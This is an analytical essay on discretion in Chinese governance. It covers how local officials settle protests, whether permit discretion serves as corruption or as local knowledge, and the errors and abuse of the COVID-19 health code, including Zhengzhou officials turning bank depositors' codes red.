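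In a short conference paper, *Austerity, Polarity and the Prospect of Regime Change*, Ching Kwan Lee (2013) notes that official statistics then showed about 500 protests a day. She argues that these protests posed little threat to the government because local officials defused them one at a time.

The centre gives local leaders a strong reason to bend rules to keep the peace. Under its evaluation system, a failure to prevent unrest can cancel out everything else a leader has achieved (Youngjoon Lee, *Strategic fiscal spending*, 2022). The centre also expects them to follow the law, and when the two demands conflict, local leaders have to decide which one to bend.

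### Bargaining over a strike

*Hitachi sale spurs Chinese strike over severance pay* (The Japan Times, 2011) describes the kind of dispute that Lee and Zhang were studying. In December 2011, more than 1,000 workers in Shenzhen stopped work at a hard-disk factory that Hitachi planned to sell to the American company Western Digital. A workers' representative said a Japanese manager had told them their years at the factory would no longer count in full, which would wipe out their severance pay. Management was avoiding the question.

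The law offered no quick way to end such a strike. Under China's 2008 Labour Contract Law, contracts stay in force when a company changes hands, so the workers could expect to keep credit for their years of service but were not entitled to a payout when the company was sold. Any official who arranged a payout to get them back to work would be going beyond the law.

Ching Kwan Lee describes how the labour bureau, the petition office, local mediators and the police usually handle a confrontation with protesters. Officials make the police presence visible and look for the leaders. Some officials told the researchers that they would have the police arrest activists and then request their release themselves, which helped turn the activists into collaborators. Officials then negotiate, splitting the protesters into groups and narrowing their demands to things that money can settle. Finally, they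 provide cash or some other material benefit, for which every basic-level government has a stability maintenance fund.

An official needs a lot of local knowledge to do this well. He has to judge which workers the others will follow, who would settle for less, how much the employer can really afford, and how soon neighbouring factories might join in. Much of this changes by the hour. He also has to bend at least two rules, by getting people money they have no clear legal right to and by using arrest as a bargaining tool.

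### Courts, petitions and favours

Officials can also steer protesters into petitions, arbitration and lawsuits, which use up their time and wear down their solidarity. Lee and Zhang call this legal-bureaucratic absorption. Lawsuits against the administration rose from 43,706 in 2006 to 223,712 in 2019, according to Youngjoon Lee, although the courts rarely sided with citizens who were fighting land seizures and redevelopment.

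Officials are flexible about which procedure they use to settle a dispute. Judges press the parties to accept mediation when the law calls for a ruling. A quarrel over village land may go to court or become an issue in a village election, and officials can then win over a protest leader who is elected village head. Software could easily stall petitioners, since a website can keep people waiting as long as an office can, but it would be harder to automate the choice of a procedure that will calm a particular village.

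The third mechanism, patron-clientelism, supplies much of the information that the other two depend on. Neighbourhood and village governments keep up ties with party members, civil servants, retirees and former protest leaders by giving them small jobs, business opportunities, honorary titles, and hiking outfits or costumes for dance competitions. In return, these people report brewing discontent and name its leaders, and the older ones use their standing in the family to calm angry relatives. Ching Kwan Lee stresses that the state must keep renewing the rewards because people no longer defer to it as they did under Mao.

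### What the method costs

Citizens have learned this pattern and sum it up in a popular jingle, "big disturbance big resolution, small disturbance small resolution, no disturbance no resolution". Officials may give nothing to someone with a good legal claim who waits patiently, while they pay a group that blocks a road.

Settlements also leave the cause of a protest in place. If a district pays one factory's workers their missing wages, the next employer has no more reason than before to pay on time. The central government has sometimes dealt with causes through national reforms, after many local protests. Lee credits years of unrest with helping to bring about a rural social insurance scheme and the abolition of agricultural taxes.

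The method also depends on money. Lee warned in 2013 that the government could no longer buy stability in a fiscal crisis.

Officials themselves can profit from unrest. Lee found that they used it to justify larger budgets and their own promotion, so they shared an interest with the protesters they were paying. Local governments therefore have reason to publicize a protest that they can blame on somebody else and then settle, even though they tend to hide news of their own wrongdoing.

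Some officials go further and use a crowd against their superiors. *Riding on the power of the masses?* (Deng, Yang and Ma, 2022) describes how local officials who oppose a decision, and whose formal objections are failing, usually leak inside information and tell the police to be unusually tolerant. The paper calls this tactic "consent instability". Officials in Changxing county, Zhejiang province, used it to win concessions in a dispute over redistricting. More rarely, officials help to organise the protest. In a similar dispute in Daye, Hubei province, the intermediaries stirred people up too much, and the officials involved faced serious consequences.

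In such cases local officials use selective non-enforcement to argue with other parts of the state. The centre may still benefit, because a large protest against redrawing a county's boundaries is evidence that the plan is unpopular. But the centre cannot easily tell how much of the anger the county's own officials encouraged. A system that enforced public-order rules automatically would deprive these officials of one of the few ways they can make an objection heard.

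### Does surveillance replace bargaining?

If police can identify the few people likely to organise a protest, a government may find it cheaper to detain them than to keep everyone else content. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) tests this idea on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the uneven spread of the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system.

The first phase, which the most advanced places had finished by 2005, linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. This helped the police track petitioners but left the central government less informed, since petitioners carry complaints that local officials would prefer it not to hear.

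Xu compares changes in spending between counties that had the completed system and counties that did not, which controls for lasting differences between counties and for national trends. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 11.6 per cent more in the counties with the system. A second model, which accounts for a county's earlier spending, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

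For the second phase, which added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012, he counts political prisoners. The cameras led to about 0.1 more detentions per county per year, or one every ten years, which is a small number but a large increase relative to the average of 0.13 per year. The gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because citizens had learned to hide.

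Welfare and farm spending meanwhile grew more slowly in counties that had completed the first phase. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so money moved to security cannot account for all of it. The camera counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, but there was no clear effect on school enrolment or welfare centres. Xu also treats lower grain and oil crop harvests as a sign of reduced public support, but harvests depend on much besides government spending.

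The study is good evidence that surveillance increased the repression of dissidents. It is much weaker evidence about bargaining, because it measures services that go to everyone rather than payments to particular groups, such as striking workers. Xu acknowledges that he cannot rule out an increase in benefits aimed at individuals. His measure of repression also includes the courts, which carry out much of the absorption that Lee and Zhang describe. The people in his prisoner data were mostly detained for political speech or organising, whereas officials typically bargain with people who want wages or compensation. Ching Kwan Lee had already found that the state repressed organised dissent while paying off economic protesters.

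Youngjoon Lee studied 31 provinces from 2006 to 2019 and found a different response to discontent. Where many people had internet access, more strikes and lawsuits led to more spending on welfare, health, education and housing. The two findings are compatible. Internet access helps citizens hear about one another's grievances, which makes the grievances riskier to ignore, while surveillance helps the police decide whom to watch. A county with a lot of both may spend more on the public and also arrest more activists.

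### Less money and more discipline

Conditions have changed since Lee and Zhang finished their fieldwork. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes growing suppression and mass surveillance after Xi Jinping took power in late 2012. Party discipline has also tightened. In October 2026, observers expected a meeting of the party's Central Committee to ratify recent purges and strengthen internal control, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026). These changes make irregular payments riskier for the officials who make them.

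Local governments also have less money to spare. By 2019 they were spending 10.3 trillion yuan more than they raised themselves, up from 172 billion in 1994, and they relied on transfers from Beijing to cover much of the gap. Many also sell land to raise money, which causes new disputes. *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, reports that protests over land seizures and forced relocation rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. The figures come from Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks protests in China. In these disputes the local government is the opposing party, and generous compensation would reduce the income it seized the land to get.

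Demand for settlements has meanwhile grown. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025 Issue 11* counted 5,343 protests in 2025, 44 per cent more than in 2024. Its counts for 2026 are lower, but *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February and roughly halved protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

How often these protests end in payment is largely unknown. Freedom House found signs of repression in 48 per cent of protests by small businesses since January 2025, up from 39 per cent before. Those signs include any police response, so some of these protests may still have ended in a deal. The true share facing repression could be higher, because censors delete posts that show police violence more often than most other posts.

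Force can also make a protest larger. In June 2026 people in Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man accused of killing cats and dogs. When police detained some of them on the first day, more residents joined, and the protest lasted four days before the authorities broke it up. An official skilled in the older methods might have sent someone to talk to the crowd before the police detained anyone.

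### What would software need in order to bargain?

An automated system could hold some of the facts a negotiator needs, such as a company's accounts, its record of paying wages and the terms of earlier settlements. It would also need a budget and permission to pay people more than the rules allow. Officials now make such payments quietly, and their superiors can avoid asking how they did it. Software would record every exception, so the central government would have to approve in advance what it now only tolerates. Soviet factory managers resisted computers for much the same reason.

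Each side also has to believe the other's promises. Xu points out that a government can go back on a deal once the crowd has left, and protesters can take the money and return. An instant transfer would reassure protesters better than an official's word does. It is harder to assure the government that protesters won't return, because local officials rely on relatives, retirees and former leaders to hold people to a deal.

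A known formula for paying protesters could attract more claims. Suppose a group of workers expects either 10,000 yuan each or a punishment that each would pay 20,000 yuan to avoid. On average, protesting is worth the risk only if the chance of payment is above two-thirds. An unpredictable official may keep the workers' estimate of that chance below two-thirds. If a system reliably pays any group of 200, a group of 150 will look for 50 more people.

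The jingle suggests that officials' unpredictability deters people less than this example implies, since citizens worked out the general pattern long ago. But citizens still have to guess how a particular official will react. With a single national system, a tactic that worked in one city would work in the next, and keeping the formula secret would help only until people compared payments. The designers could make payments partly random, but people with identical claims would receive different amounts, and Xu cites evidence that unequal benefits provoke further protest.

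A formula that left out disruption would avoid this problem. In October 2026 nine construction workers in Shantou climbed onto the roof of an apartment block to demand unpaid wages. A system that detected missing wages and recovered them from the employer, whether or not anyone protested, would have given them no reason to climb up there. Wage claims suit such a system because the law is clear and the records often exist. But it would have to act against developers and builders whose business local governments depend on, and some of those firms have no money left to recover.

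## Is officials' discretion over permits corruption or local knowledge?

An official who can refuse or delay a permit can demand a bribe for it. Between 2002 and 2015, a police officer in Beijing took more than 2.6 million yuan in bribes from 19 people who did not qualify for the city's hukou, according to Sixth Tone's *Officer Sentenced to 10 Years for 'Hukou' Profiteering*. A hukou is a household registration that affects where a family can use public schools and claim benefits. If officials mostly use their discretion to collect bribes, a state loses little by replacing them with software.

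But an official can also stop an application that looks right on paper when the facts are wrong. In 2024 an applicant named Zhao applied for a subsidy that Shenzhen pays to highly skilled people, and signed a declaration of working there full time. According to the city's decision on Zhao's appeal, officials checked Zhao's background. Zhao claimed to have worked in Shenzhen for about a third of the year in one statement and about half in another, and declined to provide phone and spending records. The officials refused the subsidy. Officials who issue permits also need to be able to question a complete file, though this case concerned a subsidy.

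### What Chinese cities automated

Shenzhen began approving some applications without human involvement in 2018. Chai and Pei (2020), in *Digital tech powers Shenzhen growth*, report that people made about 95 per cent of the city's licence applications online, though an official may still decide an application made online. One applicant told China Daily (2020) that a licence was ready to download two minutes after applying.

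The clearest example is the hukou for skilled newcomers. In Shenzhen, they used to have to take documents to the police, and the process took at least a week. In May 2024 the city connected its system to the national population database, and the journalist Cheng reported that recent graduates and people returning from abroad could finish in as little as half an hour. Guangzhou introduced a similar system in March 2025. According to China Daily (2025), its software checks a skilled worker's age, education and social security record and instantly approves qualified applicants, a review that used to take five working days on average.

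Guangzhou had already automated much of its business registration in 2017, cutting the process to ten minutes, according to China Daily's *Guangzhou pioneers AI in business registration* (2017). Like the hukou, business registration suits software because most of the relevant facts are already in government databases.

Zhejiang province's "at most one visit" reform, also translated as "run at most once", began in December 2016 and aimed to spare people repeated trips to government offices. By January 2019 people could handle every administrative procedure online, according to China Daily's *At Most One Visit* (2020). Much of the early gain came from reorganising officials. China Daily's *Businesses are starting to benefit from latest reforms* (2017) describes one district with a combined approvals department that was deciding applications 60 per cent faster than the law required, and approval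 centres that stationed officers inside growing companies. The reform spread nationwide in 2018, according to Saechang, a scholar who studied it.

These figures come mostly from governments promoting their own reforms. They are still good evidence that approvals became faster, because a drop from a week to half an hour would be large even if somewhat exaggerated. But they don't measure whether the approvals were right.

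Officials still intervene when a site needs inspecting. Shenzhen bundles the paperwork for opening a restaurant into one procedure, but the city's market regulator says this includes a food permit and a fire-safety check. The city also keeps a list of major projects whose environmental impact needs approval. Business registration depends on local staff too. Under the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's plan for 2026, neighbourhood staff help to assign address codes to premises inside parks, museums and stations, so that businesses there can get licences more easily.

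### Do bribes fall when officials lose control?

The closest Chinese evidence on bribery concerns government websites rather than automatic approval. In 2012 the central government required pilot counties to adopt a standard website that gave citizens more data and carried more information between citizens, counties and higher levels of government. Berkowitz, Lu and Wu (2023) found that bribery and the mismanagement of public money fell in these counties compared with others, and that more firms entered the market. They think the websites are a more likely explanation than better selection of county leaders. But the websites may have worked by exposing officials to their superiors, in which case the study provides little evidence about the effect of taking decisions away from officials.

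Tajikistan, another autocracy, offers a more direct test, although it concerns taxes rather than permits. In *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (2022), Oyebola Okunogbe and Victor Pouliquen used an experiment to study electronic tax filing, which reduced firms' contact with tax officials. Firms saved about five hours a month. On average, neither tax payments nor bribes changed significantly, but this average combined opposite effects. Firms that had seemed likely to evade tax paid about twice as much as before, probably because they could no longer collude with officials. Firms that had seemed less likely to evade paid less tax and fewer bribes, which suggests that officials had been overcharging them.

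The Tajik officials may well have known a lot about local firms, but they seem to have used that knowledge to decide which firms to protect and which to press for money. This supports the view that discretion in routine tax filing is corruption. It is weaker evidence about permits for dangerous businesses, where an honest official can prevent much more harm.

### Applications that are correct only on paper

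Shenzhen made it much easier to start a business in 2013 and took registration fully online that August. Registrars check only whether an application is complete and in the proper form, and applicants are responsible for its truth. By June 2020 the city's register included 1.26 million businesses that the authorities could not trace or that had lost their legal right to operate. According to Shenzhen's municipal legislature, they made up 27 per cent of all registered businesses.

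Most of these companies may not have been frauds, since closing a company was so troublesome that many owners abandoned theirs. But the legislature complained of agents who registered companies with false documents and other people's addresses. In 2023 China's State Administration for Market Regulation described fraudsters who forged papers to list state-owned companies as shareholders in their own companies, then used the supposed connection to win contracts and loans.

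Cities responded with identity checks. In April 2021 the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation told a city legislator that matching identity cards, scanning faces and requiring encrypted signatures had "in theory" ended impersonation in fully online registration. But in June 2026 it told another legislator that it had opened 2,130 cases in 2025 to consider revoking registrations, and that the number was rising every year. Some of the companies involved may have registered before the checks began. Officials settle these cases by consulting the police, courts and tax offices as needed, so they now do some of the human work during investigations that the city had removed from approval.

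Identity checks cannot stop someone who registers a company for fraudsters in his own name. In 2020 an unemployed man followed a recruiter's instructions to register a trading company online in Jiaxing, a city in Zhejiang. Fraudsters then moved victims' money through the accounts of his company and another like it. One victim had paid in 500,000 yuan and another lost more than 1.2 million, according to Zhejiang Legal Daily (2021).

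A clerk who met the man might have asked what he planned to trade, but would still have had to register the company if the papers were complete. The form-only rule had already removed the discretion to refuse, and it applies equally to human registrars and software.

### Discretion benchmarks

The centre has since limited discretion in many other decisions. In July 2022 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, told agencies throughout the country to set up discretion benchmarks by the end of 2023. A discretion benchmark is a published scale that divides a flexible legal provision into specific grades. For a fine, it lists the facts that make an offence minor or serious and the amount for each grade.

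Penalties could be absurd when officials had no such scale for setting them. Officials in the city of Yulin fined a trader 66,000 yuan because 2.5 kilograms of vegetables failed to meet standards. The fine was legal but caused a public outcry, according to China Daily's *Standards for improving business environment* (2022).

Agencies may clarify vague permit conditions, but they may not add conditions, steps or supporting documents. They also may not turn applicants away to keep numbers down where the law sets no limit. These rules remove one convenient way to extract bribes, since an official can no longer invent a document requirement and then offer to overlook it. They also prevent an honest official who has doubts about an application from demanding extra proof.

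Officials can still make exceptions with approval. If an agency's own benchmark would produce a clearly unfair result, or circumstances have changed, the agency's head or a group of officials may approve an exception and must keep a record of it. If a higher body wrote the benchmark, that body must approve the exception. The State Council also wants agencies to build the benchmarks into their software, using artificial intelligence among other tools.

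An official can use local knowledge only after putting it into words that convince a superior, which a hunch about a nervous applicant will rarely do. But the body that wrote a benchmark must promptly revise it after allowing a departure, so local knowledge can improve the rule for everyone. When officials bend rules quietly, as in the strike settlements that Lee and Zhang studied, the centre cannot learn from what they did. How well the procedure works depends on whether officials are willing to request departures, since a request draws attention to a problem in their own district.

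### Two experiments with official discretion

Two field experiments in India and Pakistan measured what officials achieve when they have more freedom or less. Rival parties compete in elections in both countries, unlike in closed autocracies, so the experiments are better evidence about what officials know than about how Chinese officials would behave.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random, so the regulator could not choose where to go. The regulator became more than twice as likely to inspect these factories and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the legal limit,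 and compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator usually concentrated its inspections on the factories it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten visits a year, while half of all factories received less than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

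This is strong evidence that the regulator knew something useful, but random selection is easy to beat. Software that ranked factories by their past emissions might do as well as the regulator or better. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. And the power to choose which factories to visit gives an official less to sell than the power to refuse a permit.

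In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) report an experiment with 600 procurement officers, who buy supplies for government offices, in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The researchers shifted authority from the monitors who approve purchases to the officers who make them, and also tested financial incentives. Greater autonomy alone reduced prices by 9 per cent without reducing quality.

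The benefit was larger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay, by contrast, had little effect unless the monitor avoided delays. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that anti-corruption policy must account for self-interest at every level of the hierarchy, including among those who enforce the rules. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, they suggest giving officers more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards.

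The result favours discretion for procurement officers, who used their local knowledge to get lower prices once the monitor had less power to delay them. A permit official, however, is more like the monitor, because other people must wait for his approval. Software that approved routine purchases at once might also have lowered prices.

### A shop licence and a chemical plant

Automating a permit saves the cost of officials' delays and bribes but gives up the harm prevention they provide, so whether a state should do it depends on which is greater. The harm prevented per application is the share of applications that are bad despite correct papers, multiplied by the chance that an official stops a bad one and by the damage it would do. These invented figures compare two permits.

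| | Shop licence | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bad applications with correct papers | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Damage from each | 50,000 yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Chance that an official stops it | 20% | 50% |
| Harm prevented per application | 100 yuan | 2.5 million yuan |
| Delays and bribes per application | 1,000 yuan | 1 million yuan |

With these figures, the state should automate the shop licence and keep officials for the chemical plant. Better officials would not change the result for shops, because even one who caught every bad shop would prevent only 500 yuan of harm per application, half of what delays and bribes cost. Shops also resemble one another, so designers who discover a common fraud can add a check that works in every city.

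Whether officials' discretion is worth keeping in the chemical plant case depends on how honest they are. If they take bribes and stop only one bad plant in ten, they prevent 500,000 yuan of harm per application but cost 1 million. Automation would then be cheaper, although many dangerous plants would go ahead under either system. At that cost, officials are worth keeping if they stop more than one bad plant in five.

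Local variation makes it hard to automate permits for industrial plants. The danger from a plant depends on factors like nearby wells, the prevailing wind, what the factory next door stores and whether the road is wide enough for fire engines. Designers can add each factor to a form once they know it matters, but an official who walks around the site may notice something the form leaves out. Pakistan's approach of giving officials freedom and auditing them afterwards suits purchases better than plants, because an auditor can still recover the money from an overpriced purchase but may not discover that a plant is badly sited until after an accident.

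Inspectors can catch companies that never apply for a permit, which neither officials nor software can do by reviewing applications. Sun and Cui (2022) report that during a routine inspection in 2017, officials in Shenzhen's Longhua district found a technology company doing work for which it had no environmental approval. They later ordered it to stop production and fined it 120,000 yuan. A city that automates permits and cuts its inspectors would lose this protection too.

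### Where the bribes could go

Software that decides applications still relies on people to supply the facts. A clerk who enters a false qualification or a few years of invented social security payments can make an unqualified applicant appear eligible for a hukou, and the approval will look correct. Linked databases make this fraud harder, since an applicant may need false entries in several departments, and investigators can use a log to identify the clerk who made each one.

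Bribes can also move to private firms. Fisman and colleagues found that after China automated its air monitors, some cities began giving contracts to the companies that ran the monitors. A chemical plant's application likewise relies on tests and assessments that an outside firm may carry out. The 2022 guidance forbids agencies to choose that firm for the applicant, which removes one way for officials to collect money through a friendly firm, but it does not stop applicants from paying the firm for a favourable report.

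The people who set the permit criteria can offer more in return for a bribe than any clerk can. A company that persuades them to shorten the required distance between chemical plants and houses gains at every site it owns, and so do its competitors. Automating the permit counter does not prevent corruption at that level. In 2024 a court sentenced Chen Rugui, a former mayor of Shenzhen, to life in prison for taking more than 108 million yuan in bribes during a 19-year career, according to Caixin's *Former Shenzhen Mayor Gets Life Sentence for Taking $15 Million Bribes* (2024). The bribes may have been unrelated to permits, but they came to about 40 times what the Beijing police officer collected.

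A state can watch a few software designers more easily than thousands of clerks, and outsiders can check published criteria for suspicious changes. But a designer who corrupts a criterion endangers every district that uses the software, not just one, as a corrupt clerk would. Complaints from many cities would soon reveal a corrupt criterion for shop licences. Accidents at chemical plants are rare, however, so a weakened safety rule could stay in force for years before anyone had reason to question it.

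## Was China's COVID-19 health code too rigid or too easy to abuse?

In February 2020 Chinese cities began using software to decide who could move around. It gave people a health code, a square on their phones whose colour determined whether they could board a bus, enter a shop or return to their own housing estate. Users complained that nobody could correct the software's mistakes and that officials could make it show any colour they liked, and there is good evidence for both complaints.

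The cities wanted a way to restrict fewer people. In the first weeks of the epidemic, local governments had cut transport links and closed off housing estates, while community workers went door to door to collect information and issue paper passes. On 2 February the central government called for a gradual return to work. Cong's *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* notes that the manual checks were repetitive and error-prone, and that some districts had expelled people travelling from Hubei, the province where the epidemic began. A code calculated from data seemed likely to be faster and fairer.

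### How a code got its colour

Alibaba and other technology companies built a three-colour code for a district of Hangzhou in early February, and Tencent released one in Shenzhen on 9 February. Within weeks more than 200 cities had reportedly adopted similar programs. Most ran inside Alipay or WeChat, which people already used for payments and messages.

Users entered their name, identity number, address, symptoms and recent travel. The software combined this with records from transport systems, phone companies and hospitals. Local governments added their own data, such as where confirmed cases were concentrated. A green code allowed free movement, a yellow code meant a week of quarantine and a red code meant two. In the early version that Cong describes, a code turned green again after the user reported normal health for seven or fourteen days in a row. Cities later demanded negative tests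 as well. No law specifically required anyone to use the code, but people could do very little without it.

Cong points out that the colour was an estimate of risk. The software detected only that two people might have met. This made a yellow code almost impossible to disprove, because someone who never fell ill could still have been at risk. Cong also found that the government had published no studies of how well the codes worked.

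Guards, shop staff and community workers checked health codes by looking at each visitor's phone at the door. In some places, visitors first had to scan a poster that logged their visit.

The rules varied from city to city. *Grid Meets Web* explains that local governments could change the algorithm that set the colours. Officials in Suzhou had theirs altered so they could mark migrant workers as provisionally safe and later withdraw that status. When a Chinese news outlet investigated yellow codes in January 2022, it could not find clear national guidelines. Many cities also refused to recognise one another's codes, and one man trying to return to work in another province collected five codes in a day. A data official in Hangzhou blamed local departments that would not share their data because holding it gave them power. Soviet ministries had built incompatible information systems for much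 the same reason.

Sun and Wang (2022), in *Governing with health code*, argue the opposite, that the code removed local power and put the centre in charge. They cite the national standards of April 2020 and a national platform that linked provincial codes, but a common data format does not determine who counts as a risk. They also tried the app only in Hangzhou, between April and June 2020. In late 2021, Caixin Global reported that cities still defined contact with an infected person differently, and that some had not published a precise definition (*More Chinese Cities Adopt Broader Space-Time Criteria*, 2021).

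### Half a million people near a phone signal

On 3 November 2021, a patient with a fever tested positive in Chengdu. The city used location data from phone companies to identify everyone whose phone had spent more than ten minutes in the same 800-metre square as an infected person's phone during the previous two weeks. It called these people "space-time companions" and turned their health codes yellow. The first search found 82,000 people within four hours. After four rounds, the total had passed 450,000, of whom 27 were infected, about one in 17,000.

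Nearly everyone the system flagged was therefore a false positive. Li, Li and colleagues, the doctors who report these figures in *Epidemic history investigation*, still recommend the method. Chengdu declared the outbreak over after three weeks without locking down the whole city, and most people flagged only had to stay home until they had two negative tests within three days. In July 2021, after three cases, the tourist city of Zhangjiajie had confined everyone, including about 11,900 visitors. Li and colleagues concede that one outbreak cannot prove the method works. Chengdu also tested its whole population, so nobody can tell how much the phone data contributed.

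So many false positives may be tolerable when a yellow code is used only to choose whom to test. The harm depended on what the code blocked. GoChengdu's city guide *Why Your Health Code Might Now Turn Yellow?* warned that not all hospitals and clinics could accept space-time companions and directed them to a list of designated ones. Someone who needed urgent treatment could lose time because of an infection they almost certainly did not have.

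Some mistakes did much more harm. Yu, Brady and Zhao (2022), in *Digital geographies of the bug*, collected 507 posts about the codes from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. One man flew from Lanzhou to Tianjin, and his code turned red for no reason he could discover. The mayor's hotline promised a reply in a day or two. No hotel would take him, and he spent a cold, wet night on the street. A student went to an island near Macau with three friends, and phone records placed her, but not them, in Macau. Phone masts locate people imprecisely, so anyone near a boundary could appear to have crossed it.

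The code also excluded people without a working smartphone. A 91-year-old man in Guangzhou had taken the subway between his two sons' homes every day for a decade, but in March 2020 he could no longer enter the station. Yu and colleagues warn that Zhihu's users are mostly young, urban and educated, and that those with bad experiences were probably more likely to post. The posts show what kinds of error occurred but not how common they were.

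### People who overrode the algorithm

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Liu (2021), in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*. Between April and June 2020, Liu and two assistants interviewed 38 residents of 15 provinces, whose average age was 29. All but one had always had a green code, so they knew more about routine checks than about having a red one.

Many of them thought inspectors were too lax. Supermarkets waved customers through because they wanted the business. One neighbourhood inspector skipped the people he knew, and at an estate in Shanghai anyone who spoke the local dialect could walk in unchecked. But a guard at an office building refused to readmit a woman whose phone had died while she was collecting a delivery, although he had seen her leave five minutes earlier. She argued with him for twenty minutes before he gave in.

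Local governments changed the system too. One community office issued paper certificates to older residents who could not use the app. Another interviewee's grandmother could use such a certificate to leave her housing estate but not to board the subway.

Other local governments were stricter than the algorithm. A journalist near Wuhan finished a month's quarantine and got a green code, but local officials told him that "big data" had produced the code and that he had to stay home for two more weeks. A retired teacher drove from Harbin to Qingdao with green codes from both cities. Neighbours noticed his number plate and reported him, and five people came to order him into quarantine.

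The local knowledge behind these exceptions varied in quality. The community office knew that some residents had no smartphone and solved a real problem for them. A guard can tell from a Shanghai accent that a visitor is local, but that has little to do with whether the visitor is infectious. The teacher's neighbours may have had a point, since Harbin had an outbreak at the time.

Incentives explain much of the pattern. Shops that checked carefully lost customers. Senior officials risked punishment if an outbreak began in their area, so local governments had more reason to add restrictions than to lift them.

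Residents adapted by giving inaccurate information. Some showed old screenshots of a green code, and others filled in forms at random because each new city asked the same questions. A law student with a chronic cough told Liu that she had left it off her form to avoid trouble. One of the Zhihu users honestly reported a stuffy nose, caused by chronic rhinitis, and spent almost twenty days in quarantine with a red code. A doctor could have told rhinitis from COVID-19 with a few questions and a test. The form gave people with harmless symptoms a reason to hide them, and it could not distinguish these people from infected people who hid theirs.

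### Getting a yellow code changed

In *Red, Yellow, Green* (Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, 2023), two of the three researchers describe what happened to them, their relatives and their friends in Shenzhen and Changsha in 2022. By then a code could turn yellow simply because its owner had missed a test.

Hailing Zhao's aunt in Shenzhen had lung surgery and could not go out to be tested. A government worker called to warn her that her yellow code would soon turn red, which could mean forced quarantine. She accepted the red code and promised to stay home, and the worker believed her and agreed that nobody would come to her home. The worker's discretion softened the consequences of the software's rule.

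In October Zhao took a test at about 8 p.m. and received a negative result at about 2 a.m., but two hours later her code turned yellow. Almost every household in her building had someone in the same position. A testing worker guessed that the district government wanted to keep everyone indoors. The guess may have been wrong, but neither Zhao nor the worker could tell whether a rule, a fault or somebody's decision had turned the codes yellow.

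In Changsha, Han Tao's friend Jing received a message saying she had crossed paths with an infected person at a quarantine hotel. She had never been near the hotel, and Tao, who had travelled with her, got no message. Jing waited 50 minutes for the helpline, which could not change her code because the platform was under maintenance. The district disease-control centre sent her to the community office. A worker there admitted the code might be a mistake but said many departments could turn a code yellow and the office could not undo it. Under a district rule, the office would forward only urgent complaints, such as those from people with a ticket to leave that day. Jing returned the next morning after more tests, and the same worker agreed to submit her complaint. Her code turned green within seconds.

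The correction was easy to make, but it was hard to reach someone both able and willing to make it. The community worker could see from a map that the message was implausible, but the people who could change the colour had never met Jing. Tao found it surprisingly useful to know which community office served her parents' home. These are the experiences of a few researchers and their friends, and people with less time or fewer local contacts would probably have found it harder to get a correction.

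### The depositors of Zhengzhou

Officials with access to the system could change a colour much more easily. In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings, and in late May depositors protested outside the banking regulator in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. More depositors planned to come in June. Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that several depositors' codes turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station. Phoebe Zhang reported in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed depositors and sent them home.

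China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports the findings of an investigation by the city's party disciplinary body. Feng Xianbin, who ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, and his deputy decided to make the depositors' codes turn red when scanned. Feng was also a senior official on the party commission that oversees the police and courts. They asked two officials responsible for social stability and health codes, and a manager at the city's big data company, to carry out the change.

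Zhengzhou officials turned the health codes of 1,317 people red. Of these people, 446 had already arrived in Henan and 871 were outside the province. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* explains that many had scanned Zhengzhou's code from home before travelling. One depositor said that the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red. Another depositor, in Qingdao, found that her Qingdao code turned red a week after her Zhengzhou code.

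Feng lost his party and government posts. His deputy received a serious party warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that these were internal party punishments and that legal responsibility was still unsettled. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists.

Under the Golden Shield surveillance system, local police still had to find each petitioner they wanted to stop. With the health code, stopping people took much less work. Once somebody had changed the record, station staff and shop guards enforced the restriction without knowing its purpose. The red code also made a political decision look like a medical one, because a guard could not tell whether its owner had been near the virus or had been flagged for having money in a particular bank.

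In July it seemed to happen again. Nine depositors in different provinces told Sixth Tone (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022) that their codes had turned red, just as about 400 people were planning to travel to Zhengzhou. One woman's code turned green within minutes of her calling the city's hotline. The city blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade. The codes often malfunctioned without explanation, so that could be true, but it was also a convenient excuse for the same reason.

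The officials were exposed partly because they targeted so many people at once. More than a thousand strangers with only their bank in common could compare their phones and see the pattern. An official who turned one activist's code red would have been much harder to catch, so the lack of other proven cases on this scale is weak evidence that such abuse was rare.

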